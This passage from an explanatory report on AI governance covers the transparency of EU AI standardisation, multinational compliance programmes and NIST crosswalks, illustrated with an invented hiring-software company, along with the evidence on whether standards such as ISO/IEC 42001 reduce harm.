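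The category of independent experts is also hard to interpret, since an independent consultant may have technology companies as clients. Outsiders cannot check whether this is the case, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

The Commission also argued that its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that make AI, and much of the necessary expertise with them. This is a good reason not to exclude those companies, but it doesn't explain why their employees should be anonymous. A public list of experts and their employers would show who took part, and Larkmoor's engineer could still attend.

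The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether industry dominates the committee.

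### Civil society and the inclusiveness group

EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standardisation. All four have followed JTC 21's work. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, but it represents companies, so its role does not address the complaint about civil society.

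The EU gives the four organisations a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards. The trade unions' share is €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that the organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with weak participation at national level. Weak national participation is a serious problem because the organisations, like Larkmoor, can comment on a draft but cannot vote on it.

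Small Business Standards and the trade unions started the inclusiveness group in January 2023. It meets monthly, has run workshops and publishes a newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to help more people take part in preparing the standards. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC replied to the Ombudsman's questions. The group also proposed improvements after its questionnaire, but the proposals are on a platform the public can't access.

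These efforts have made the work easier to follow, but it is less clear whether they have changed the standards. ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clear consumer protection. The October 2025 draft has an annex on consulting affected people about their fundamental rights, which is the kind of material such groups want. But the annex is "informative", meaning companies may ignore it and still follow the standard.

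### Paywalls and closed drafts

Companies usually have to buy the standards they follow. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have weakened this sales model. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to the harmonised standards at issue, because citizens should be able to read the law.

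The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, but only once it has cited them. By that reasoning, anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026. A rejected applicant could use it to check how Larkmoor's quality system is supposed to handle complaints. She would have no such right to read ISO/IEC 42001, which CEN has adopted but the Commission has not cited.

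Draft standards are still not generally public. The Commission argues that minutes, contributions and draft texts have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm the business of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but finding the text can be difficult. One reader responding to Smith's commentary on EN 18286 asked where people outside the process could see the draft. If all national bodies showed drafts online free of charge, as some do, the enquiry would be more public without giving away the finished standards.

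### Engineers and questions of rights

Some technical choices determine how much protection a right gives. If a standard allowed wrongful rejection rates to differ by up to two percentage points between groups, it would help set how much unequal treatment European law allows in practice. Most members of an AI standards committee were chosen for their knowledge of software, and voters cannot remove them.

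The Commission replies that the act lays down the rights and that its officials check whether each standard offers the protection the act demands. Parliament and the member states can also object, and Equinet, a network of public bodies that deal with discrimination, takes part in JTC 21. These are real safeguards, but officials can more easily see that a clause contradicts the law than that a two-point limit should have been one point.

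If the standard left out the number, Larkmoor would have to set its own limit, with less expertise in discrimination law than the committee has and a commercial interest in the result. It would be better for equality bodies or legislators to set the limit and for engineers to specify how to measure compliance, including the sample size and the groups to compare. The Commission could do this through common specifications, which it has so far treated as a last resort.

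## How multinational organisations run one programme across jurisdictions

Multinational organisations usually run one AI programme, with common controls for every country and additions where a local law or customer requires more. This saves work because laws and voluntary standards cover similar subjects, such as risk, notice and human oversight. Their requirements are seldom identical, so a company has to know which of its controls satisfy more than one law or standard. Crosswalks, tables that match one framework's requirements to another's, can help, but NIST's crosswalks to ISO/IEC 42001 and to Singapore's guidance do not show how close each match is.

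### The usual design

A typical programme has seven parts, and headquarters and local units share the work on each. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company headquartered in Dublin, has small offices in New York and Singapore.

| Part | Headquarters | Local office |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Defines what counts as an AI system and keeps the list | Reports every system it buys, builds or switches on |
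| Risk tiers | Sets the criteria and rechecks a sample | Proposes a tier for each system |
| Core controls | Writes them once for all countries | Carries them out and keeps the evidence |
| Local additions | Checks that they don't conflict with the core | Follows local law and adds what is missing |
| Approval | A committee decides on high-risk systems | Decides on the rest; can block a launch that breaks local law |
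| Supplier checks | Negotiates with suppliers that serve the whole company | Checks local suppliers |
| Monitoring | Compares results between countries and can suspend a system | Watches daily performance and handles complaints |

The inventory of AI systems comes first because nobody can assess a system they don't know about. A central team in Dublin might never hear that the Singapore office had switched on an AI feature in its payroll software, so the local staff have to report it.

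The risk tier determines how much work each system gets. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, describes how banks judge an AI system by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Larkmoor could use the same criteria for its 40 systems. If a full assessment takes 80 hours, fully assessing all 40 would take 3,200 hours, nearly two years' work for one person. The total falls to 175 hours if only the hiring software gets a full assessment, four medium-risk systems get 15 hours each and the other 35 get one hour each.

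The saving depends on putting each system in the right tier. A manager who wants a quick launch has a reason to call a system low-risk, so headquarters should recheck some of the systems rated low-risk.

Core controls are easier to maintain if they describe a result that staff can check, such as "a recruiter can reverse any rejection", instead of quoting one country's law. Larkmoor would list the laws and standards that each control helps to satisfy, so that when a law changes, the compliance staff can see which controls to review.

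Tokyo College's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a guide to the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), divides the work of building a programme like this into seven phases and identifies the departments responsible for each. Companies should reach phase four or five before they publish a Hiroshima report.

### What NIST's crosswalks show

NIST publishes crosswalks from its AI RMF to several ISO/IEC standards and to guidance from Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Outside organisations wrote many of these crosswalks. NIST warns on its *Crosswalk Documents* page that a listing does not imply that it endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

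Microsoft supplied the NIST crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. It refers to the final draft of the standard, not the published text, and contains some slips, such as labelling item B.2.2 "AI policy" in most rows but "Customers" in one. A company has to buy a copy of the standard to check the matches.

The larger problem is that the crosswalk lists matches without labelling how close they are. Three labels would be enough for most companies:

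- Equal: whoever meets one requirement also meets the other.
- Partial: the requirements overlap, but at least one asks for something more.
- Related: both concern the same subject, but meeting one says little about the other.

Judging by their wording, three of the matches with ISO/IEC 42001 would get different labels:

| NIST outcome | Matched items in ISO/IEC 42001 | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
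| Plan and document responses to high-priority risks (Manage 1.3) | Includes AI risk treatment (6.1.3) | Close to equal | Both call for a documented decision on how to treat a risk |
| Evaluate fairness and bias (Measure 2.11) | Assess effects on individuals and society (B.5.4, B.5.5) | Partial | An assessment can discuss unfairness without measuring error rates |
| Keep an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) | Document data, tools, computing and staff (B.4.2 to B.4.6) | Related | Records about known systems do not reveal unknown ones |

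The last match could badly mislead Larkmoor, because the company could document every dataset and tool behind the three systems covered by its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have no list of its other 37 systems.

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's more exact method for comparing cybersecurity and privacy documents. In its strictest form, an analyst records whether one requirement is equal to another, narrower, broader, overlapping or unrelated. The direction matters because a company that tests for bias every six months also satisfies a rule that requires yearly tests, but the reverse is not true. The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies this method to ISO/IEC 42001 and includes the label "no relationship".

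### The Singaporean and Japanese crosswalks

Singapore has two crosswalks, both to AI Verify, its testing framework and software toolkit. NIST (2023) matched the 19 broad categories of the AI RMF to numbered checks in AI Verify. Some matches are very broad. Govern 4, for example, which covers a culture that considers and communicates risk, corresponds to every fairness check from 7.1 to 7.9, among others. A company can use such a match to find the relevant section, but not to decide whether it has done enough.

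The second crosswalk, NIST (2025), is much finer, matching more than 200 suggested actions in the Generative AI Profile to individual checks, but this precision can be misleading. Thirteen actions map to the same check, Accountability 9.1.1, which is unlikely to cover all of them fully. Only one action maps to a check on human agency and oversight. Four of the five actions under Govern 3.2, which concerns the division of roles between people and AI, map to the accountability check instead, so a compliance officer who searched the table for "human oversight" would miss them.

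Unlike the other crosswalks, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, which compares the AI RMF with Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, has a column on similarities and differences. For 33 of its 39 topics, the entry is "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means only that nobody identified a major conceptual difference.

The remaining six entries are the most useful. For example, both documents cover retiring an AI system, but NIST emphasises shutting it down safely, while Japan's guidelines focus on telling stakeholders what they need to know afterwards. A company that safely shut down a hiring tool without telling the employers who used it would address NIST's emphasis but not Japan's.

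Public reports can't replace this comparison. The OECD warns that taking part in the Hiroshima reporting framework does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them.

### Four controls in three jurisdictions

Larkmoor could use its hiring software as a test case to check how well four common controls meet the duties that apply in its three markets. The table covers the duties of both Larkmoor and the employers that use its software.

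| Control | EU (from December 2027) | United States | Singapore | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | NIST Map 5.1 (voluntary); yearly independent bias audit in New York City | Assess likelihood and severity of harm (voluntary) | Partial |
| Notice to applicants | Tell them that high-risk AI helps to make the decision | New York City: at least ten business days before use, with the qualifications and characteristics assessed | Tell people that AI is in use (voluntary); data protection law covers the purpose of using their data | Partial |
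| Human review | A competent person with authority can override the system | NIST Map 3.5 (voluntary); no general federal duty | Match human involvement to the likely harm (voluntary) | Partial |
| Logging | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Federal rules: employers keep hiring records for a year; California: four years for automated-decision data | Keep an audit trail (voluntary); stop keeping personal data when there is no longer a need | Partial |

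Larkmoor can avoid doing the work three times, even though none of the four controls is the same in all three markets. It could test its software once on qualified applicants and use the results in its EU risk file, its NIST records and its AI Verify report. For New York City, an independent auditor would also have to calculate the ratios the law requires. The notice could use the same text everywhere, apart from a local paragraph and date. The software could keep the same log everywhere but delete it on different dates.

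A crosswalk can create a false match, for example on human review. Suppose Larkmoor wants to extend its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to the hiring software, and its compliance officer needs to know whether the existing paperwork covers human review. She looks up Map 3.5, under which an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. The crosswalk matches it to three items in ISO/IEC 42001: design processes (B.6.1.3), technical documentation (B.6.2.7) and information for users (B.8.2).

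Larkmoor has all three. Under its manual, recruiters must also confirm every rejection, so she marks the control as complete for the EU, the United States and Singapore. But an update last month removed the override button for customers on the basic plan. Although the documents are in order, recruiters on that plan don't have the ability to reverse a rejection in the software, which the EU AI Act requires them to have.

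She would have found the fault if she had asked for proof of the result as well as the document. A dated record of a recruiter reversing a test rejection on each plan would have been enough. She can use the crosswalk to identify which documents to read, but she has to write the test herself.

### Four companies and what they changed

AstraZeneca, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Microsoft have each tried to apply common rules across a large organisation. Outside researchers have studied only AstraZeneca in much depth, and the other accounts come from the companies themselves.

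AstraZeneca, the British-Swedish drug maker, published principles for the ethical use of data and AI in 2020. *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company then added company-wide compliance documents, a playbook for staff, an internal advice service, a board to resolve difficult cases, and audits with independent parties. Several of the paper's writers worked at AstraZeneca.

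Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit, which compares an organisation's conduct with ethical principles. The main difficulties were common in large companies. AstraZeneca had to agree on common standards across units used to running themselves, decide what the audit should cover, persuade staff to change how they worked, and find a way to measure results. Technical measures of fairness, which dominated earlier research on such audits, were less of a problem. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, so the study was not fully independent, but its emphasis on the company's difficulties makes it more credible.

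Hitachi's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how an AI governance body under the chief legal officer writes the rules for the Japanese industrial group. Teams in each department assess individual projects with the staff on site. Projects that affect human life or fundamental rights, or influence people's emotions and thoughts, count as high-risk and go to a specialist committee. A supervisory committee with outside advisers receives reports of incidents.

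This arrangement puts decisions close to the people who know each project, but high-risk cases reach the specialists only if the department's team recognises them. A team assessing software that schedules maintenance staff might treat it as an efficiency tool and overlook its effect on workers' rights. Hitachi does not develop its own large language models, so, like Larkmoor, it depends on suppliers for part of the evidence.

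Fujitsu, a Japanese technology group, treats AI risk as a matter of product quality. Under its global quality guideline, staff write more specific rules for each country, product and service. Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two changes to the quality process: an ethics check to help decide whether a project should go ahead, and a risk assessment that covers quality, security and ethics. Its AI governance headquarters has also told staff throughout the company how to respond to the AI Act's prohibitions.

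The report also shows that a global programme can cover less in practice than its description suggests. In one answer, Fujitsu presents AI risk assessment as part of quality assurance across the whole group, while in another it states that it had deployed the two checks "in Japan". The company shares the findings with its regions, but a project outside Japan may not have gone through the same checks at the time. Fujitsu and Hitachi both filed newer Hiroshima reports in October 2026, so their arrangements may have changed.

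Microsoft develops AI models and sells cloud services and software built on them. It rebuilt its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, this year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that some core requirements always apply and others apply only in particular situations. Staff find the relevant ones by asking whether they are working on a model, a platform service or an application, and whether Microsoft is developing or deploying it. Microsoft can then change the requirements for a particular situation without revising the whole standard.

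According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, over 30% of them involving AI agents. In the same period, it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. About 30% of the sensitive cases came from staff who build custom systems for customers, so a review limited to standard products would have missed them.

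| Company | Main concrete change | Where the rules come from | What the evidence leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Playbook, advice service, board for hard cases, outside audit | Company-wide principles and compliance documents | Effect on patients or staff |
| Hitachi | Specialist committee for high-risk projects | Governance body under the chief legal officer | Whether departments recognise every high-risk project |
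| Fujitsu | Ethics check and risk assessment in the quality process | Global guideline plus country and product rules | How far the checks reached beyond Japan |
| Microsoft | Core requirements plus others for particular situations | One standard, organised by technology and role | How much the reviews improved the products |

All four organisations built on structures they already had, such as quality control or legal review. This is cheaper than creating a separate AI department and uses procedures that staff know, but it can also narrow the range of problems a company looks for. Quality engineers are trained to find defects, and may not see a problem in a hiring tool that works as the customer asked but rejects people with career breaks.

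### Obstacles

Companies often fail at the first step because they don't know which AI systems they have. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) checked the inventories of 20 federal agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Five inventories were comprehensive, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. The agencies had been ordered to compile these lists, so companies with no such requirement may do worse. AstraZeneca's experience suggests one cause is that people must first agree on what counts as AI. The definition can be so broad that it includes every spreadsheet with a forecast, or so narrow that it leaves out tools that affect people.

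Responsibility for a system can also be unclear. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 companies that had filed Hiroshima reports. Some companies both develop and use AI, and their staff did not know which role to answer for. Several Japanese companies struggled to coordinate the departments involved. In a few cases, the only interviewee was the person in charge at a foreign company's Japanese branch, who may not have known how decisions were made at headquarters.

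An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021), drew on interviews with 26 practitioners and found that responsible AI work often depended on motivated individuals acting outside their formal roles. Such people can start a programme, but it may stop when they leave.

Suppliers often withhold the information a company needs. In its 2024 review, the Monetary Authority of Singapore described how banks made up for this with extra tests, contingency plans and contract terms. Larkmoor could run similar tests on the language model it buys, but it can only see the model's answers. If the developer updates the model without notice, Larkmoor's results may be out of date. Its contract should therefore require enough notice of each update for Larkmoor to repeat its bias test.

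Cost depends heavily on what a company already has. Some of the companies that Ema and colleagues studied could answer the Hiroshima questionnaire mostly by rearranging published material, while others had to gather new information and write new documents. A small company like Larkmoor also has fewer products to spread the cost across.

Conflicting terms make this harder. Ema and colleagues found that companies used "safety", "quality" and "transparency" with slightly different meanings in the Hiroshima reports. The names of legal roles also differ between jurisdictions. Under the EU AI Act, the company that makes Larkmoor's language model is a "provider" of a general-purpose model, and Larkmoor is a "provider" of a hiring system. Japan's guidelines would call the model maker an "AI developer" and only Larkmoor an "AI provider". If a global contract requires "the provider" to report incidents,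 each company could believe that the other has the duty.

The interviews probably understate these obstacles, because all 11 companies, seven of them Japanese, had succeeded in filing a report. Companies that gave up would have described more problems with cost and coordination.

### The strictest rule everywhere, or different rules by country?

A company can apply the strictest rule it faces in every country, or follow each country's own rules. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules outside the EU because one standard is cheaper than several. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that companies in the first round of Hiroshima reports stressed EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. The reports are weak evidence of the effect, because a company can draw on EU law in its policy without giving customers outside the EU the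 same protection.

The argument for one strict rule is strongest for features built into the product. Once Larkmoor has added an override for its EU customers, switching it on elsewhere takes almost no extra work. A second version without it would need its own tests and manual, and someone could install the wrong one. A single version also gives all applicants the same protection, which matters because a wrongful rejection does as much harm in Singapore as in Dublin.

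However, "strictest" has no clear meaning when rules conflict. California requires automated-decision data to be kept for four years, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. If Larkmoor's customers kept every applicant's data for four years, they could breach EU data protection law, which limits storage to what is necessary. A shorter period everywhere would break the California rule. Bias audits raise a similar problem because New York City requires results by sex and by race or ethnicity, while EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. Larkmoor therefore can't use one retention period or one set of demographic questions in all its markets.

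Applying the strictest rule everywhere can also be wasteful. If every employer had to give New York City's ten business days' notice, a shop in Singapore that needed staff within a week could not use the software. The delay would do little for applicants there, who have no matching right to exercise in that time. Larkmoor would also depend on one legislature's timetable. A company that prepared all its markets for the AI Act's original deadline would have finished more than a year too early.

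Varying everything by country also creates problems. Ten local versions of a control need ten owners, and each software change requires ten reviews. Local managers may also treat the legal minimum as the target. Singapore's guidance on human review is voluntary, so the office there could drop the review and still formally comply with the guidance.

The best arrangement is therefore a strict common core with limited local variation. Larkmoor should build the override, the logs and the tests for each group into every version, and let local offices set notice dates, retention periods and demographic categories. Microsoft and Fujitsu broadly follow this pattern: Microsoft combines core requirements with situation-specific ones, and Fujitsu supplements a global guideline with country rules.

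Some choices will still be difficult because they involve staff time as well as software. Suppose 2,000 people a year fail Larkmoor's screening at an employer in Singapore, and 5% of them would ask for a human review if offered one. At ten minutes each, the 100 reviews would take about 17 hours a year. There may be no Singaporean rule requiring these reviews, but the employer would need a better reason than staff time to refuse them.

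## How widely the standards are used and whether they reduce harm

Many more companies have an AI strategy than name a standard they follow. No known published study has shown that ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF reduces harm to people. Older management standards have been studied for longer, and the better studies of them find modest benefits, which depend on whether an organisation uses the standard in its daily work or only obtains the certificate.

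### Counting certificates

The best source for the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is the ISO Survey, a yearly count of valid certificates by country and sector. The 2024 edition covered 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The 2025 edition, published this autumn, is the first to include it, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies. That edition covers accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025.

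Before this count, in early 2026, consultancies' websites gave totals ranging from "over 100" to "fewer than 500". Some writers may have counted only accredited certificates while others counted all of them, or they may have used different sources, such as a register or press releases. These totals are therefore not a reliable basis for calculating a growth rate.

Older standards are far more common. ISO 9001, on quality management, had 1,611,729 valid certificates at the end of 2025, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, had 739,390. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had 96,709 at the end of 2024.

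Accredited auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 are also still scarce in some places. By September 2026, the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four certification bodies for the standard (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*). Even BSI, one of the largest certification bodies, obtained its American accreditation only in March (BSI, 2026).

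The official counts have gaps too. The 2024 figures came from CertSearch, an international register of certificates. Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, reports that a rule of the International Accreditation Forum led certification bodies to upload more than 2.5 million certifications to the register. But Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the rule. It warns in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that voluntary uploads may be unlawful because the register stores data in a non-EU country. A table of certificates by country could therefore understate Germany's share.

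Changes in reporting can also look like changes in use. The recorded number of ISO 9001 certificates rose by 76%, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. Much of that increase is probably artificial because China did not report for 2023, as Kline explains in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. Figures by sector need similar care because about 10% of certificates in older editions had no assigned sector, according to Mesopartner, a consultancy.

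### What companies disclose

The largest dataset on companies' AI governance comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, and UNESCO. Researchers chose 2,972 mostly large companies in 11 sectors, with more from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights. A language model searched the companies' reports, policies and websites, and filled in an answer only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

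| What the company discloses | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| Adherence to at least one AI governance code, standard or framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Structured AI training with comprehensive coverage | 12% |

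The report also gives a figure of 28.7% for adherence to a framework, but its other figures support 13%. For example, 43.7% of the sample has an AI strategy, and about 27% of those companies also name a framework, which is about 12% of the sample. Adherence to a framework varies by sector, from 34.4% in communication services to 2.9% in energy.

Among the companies that name a framework, 53% cite the EU AI Act, 12% the NIST AI RMF and 10% ISO/IEC standards on AI. The EU AI Act, the most cited, is a law, and nearly half of the companies that cite it operate outside the EU. About 46 companies cite NIST and 39 cite ISO/IEC, each less than 2% of the whole sample. The language model's mistakes could noticeably inflate counts this small. If it wrongly credited only 1% of the sample with using the NIST framework, that would add about 30 companies.

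These figures measure disclosure, so they can miss companies that use a framework without saying so publicly. An American bank, for example, might apply the NIST AI RMF for its examiners but not mention it in its annual report. Thomson Reuters, which set up the foundation, writes that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the report found only that these companies do not report any.

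Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers* reports that only 7% of 1,279 Asian companies disclose how they protect workers from harm by AI. Asian companies may have fewer safeguards than companies elsewhere, or they may publish less about the safeguards they have.

Other researchers ask companies directly. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), Anka Reuel and colleagues at Stanford and the consultancy Accenture asked 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions about governance, monitoring and measures against particular risks, such as discrimination and privacy failures. They found that organisations had made progress, but many had not put their plans into practice. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index used data from the project.

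Neither source supports the high rates of NIST framework adoption that some commercial websites report for Fortune 500 companies, and those rates cannot be traced to any survey. NIST could not supply them either, because companies don't have to tell it that they use the framework.

### Why stated adoption overstates practice

Surveys overstate adoption when companies that follow a framework are more willing to answer than those that don't. If they were four times as likely to reply, a true adoption rate of 20% would appear as 50%. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO reduced this bias by choosing the companies themselves. The Hiroshima reports are still open to it because every company on the OECD's register volunteered.

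A certificate can also cover only a small part of a company's AI. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered four services, although the company sold many more. The Italian company Almawave's certificate covers a single AI platform, according to DNV's *Almawave earns ISO/IEC 42001 certification*. Both companies stated what their certificates covered, but a count of certified companies would not reflect these limits.

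Other certificates have broad scopes that are hard to interpret. ACM Cert (2026) certified the consultancy EY Advisory in Italy for activities from the design of AI systems to their use and monitoring. A client would still have to ask whether the certificate covered the system it was buying.

The widest gap is between policies and controls. In the foundation's dataset, 40% of companies report that a board or committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% report a policy for human oversight of the systems themselves. Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company, could give its board responsibility for AI at a single meeting, but it would need months to build an override, train recruiters to use it and check that they did. Outsiders can easily find the board's decision in the annual report, but they rarely see whether the company did the other work.

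Even a legal duty to publish may have little visible effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for the bias audits and notices that New York City's law on hiring tools requires. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so an applicant would seldom find an audit to read. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

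### What would show an effect on harm

To show that a standard reduces harm, researchers would have to measure the harm before and after companies adopted it, and compare the change with the change at similar companies that did not. In an example with invented figures, outsiders test the hiring software of 40 suppliers that obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and 40 that don't:

| | Qualified applicants wrongly rejected, before | After two years | Change |
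|---|---|---|---|
| Certified suppliers | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
| Other suppliers | 8% | 7% | −1 point |

Certification might explain only one point of the three-point difference in error rates between certified and uncertified suppliers, though a sales brochure could truthfully advertise all three. Certified suppliers were already two points better before certification, and all suppliers' software improved by at least one point. The remaining one-point difference could also have another cause, such as new managers who both sought the certificate and hired better engineers.

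The strongest design would remove that doubt by assigning certification at random. Few companies would let a researcher decide whether they adopted a standard, but a government could invite more small companies to apply for free audits than it could fund, then choose among them by lottery. The study of pollution auditors in Gujarat used random assignment in a similar way.

Incident totals would be a poor measure of whether the standards reduce harm, because they can rise when a newly certified company gets better at detecting problems. Tests of the software by outsiders avoid this problem.

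Serious harm is also rare, so a study of it would have to be large. If 2% of uncertified companies caused a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are too few makers of hiring software for that. A study of Larkmoor's industry would have to use frequent outcomes, such as wrongful rejections, and assume that whatever reduces them also helps to prevent serious incidents.

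### Direct evidence for AI

The closest direct evidence concerns public testing rather than a management standard. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The programs were wrong in about 21% to 35% of cases for women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions and found that error rates for these women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

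Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The two companies' error rates for darker-skinned women were 31% and 22.5%. This suggests that publicity about a specific failure can lead companies to fix it. But there were only five companies, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving as well. A better score on one set of photographs also doesn't show that fewer people were harmed when the systems were used.

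The test differed from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit in almost every way that might explain its effect. Outsiders chose the measure, used the same photographs for every company and published each company's results by name. In a certification audit, Larkmoor would choose its own limit and the findings would stay private.

Other evidence for the benefits of AI governance measures revenue rather than harm. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite Thomson Reuters research that found organisations with visible AI strategies were twice as likely to gain revenue from AI as those with informal approaches. But companies that invest heavily in AI may be more likely both to write a strategy and to earn money from AI. Higher revenue at Larkmoor also would not show how its software affects the applicants it rejects.

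Studies of particular measures provide only partial evidence on whether the standards reduce harm. Experiments on human oversight show that reviewers often fail to correct a biased system, and the transparency index shows that scoring can lead developers to disclose more. An employer can't determine from either finding whether a supplier that follows the NIST framework harms fewer people than one that doesn't.

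### Studies of older management standards

Environmental management has the best evidence, because American law requires large industrial sites to report their toxic emissions whether or not they are certified to a standard. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 sites that the US Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Sites with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after the study allowed for each site's earlier emissions and legal record, and for the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to seek certification.

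The "weak sword" in the title refers to the standard's limited means of enforcement. Auditors check certified sites but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, do not have to publish their findings. The study is therefore evidence that a management standard can work without public disclosure, at least where a regulator also monitors the sites.

However, Philippe Barla's *ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance in Quebec's pulp and paper industry* (2007) followed 37 mills and found that certification did not reduce their discharges of suspended solids. Its sample was much smaller, but Barla had monthly measurements from one industry, which makes the mills easier to compare.

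Differences in how companies use the standard could explain some of the disagreement. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that certified sites that applied ISO 14001 well had better environmental results than those that applied it poorly. A site that applies it poorly might prepare its records shortly before each audit and ignore the procedures for the rest of the year. Both kinds of site hold the same certificate, so an average across all certified sites can hide a benefit that only some of them see.

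Customers can influence which kind a company becomes. Christmann and Glen Taylor's *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (2006) surveyed Chinese companies with certificates for ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. Companies applied the standard more seriously when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish failures. If an employer asked Larkmoor only for a copy of its certificate, Larkmoor would have little reason to do more than pass the audit, but it would have a much stronger reason if the employer asked for error rates by group every six months.

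The most careful evidence on how ISO 9001 affects people's welfare concerns employees. David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about the quality of products, so its effect on safety was likely to be small. The study did not measure effects on customers.

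Evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 is weaker, although it is the closest of these standards in subject to ISO/IEC 42001. Studies such as *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) examine business results rather than whether customers lose less data. Break-ins are also hard to compare, because companies seldom publish complete records of them and those with better monitoring discover more.

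Voluntary codes without outside audits have a worse record. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme that then had no such audits, were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme did not necessarily cause this, since companies with poor records may have joined to protect their reputations, but customers would have been wrong to take membership as a sign of faster improvement.

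### How far the comparison carries

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure and accreditation system as the older standards, and many of the same firms do the audits. Some companies are therefore likely to get certified without changing how they work, as some did under the older standards, and Aravind and Christmann's result is probably the safest to apply to AI.

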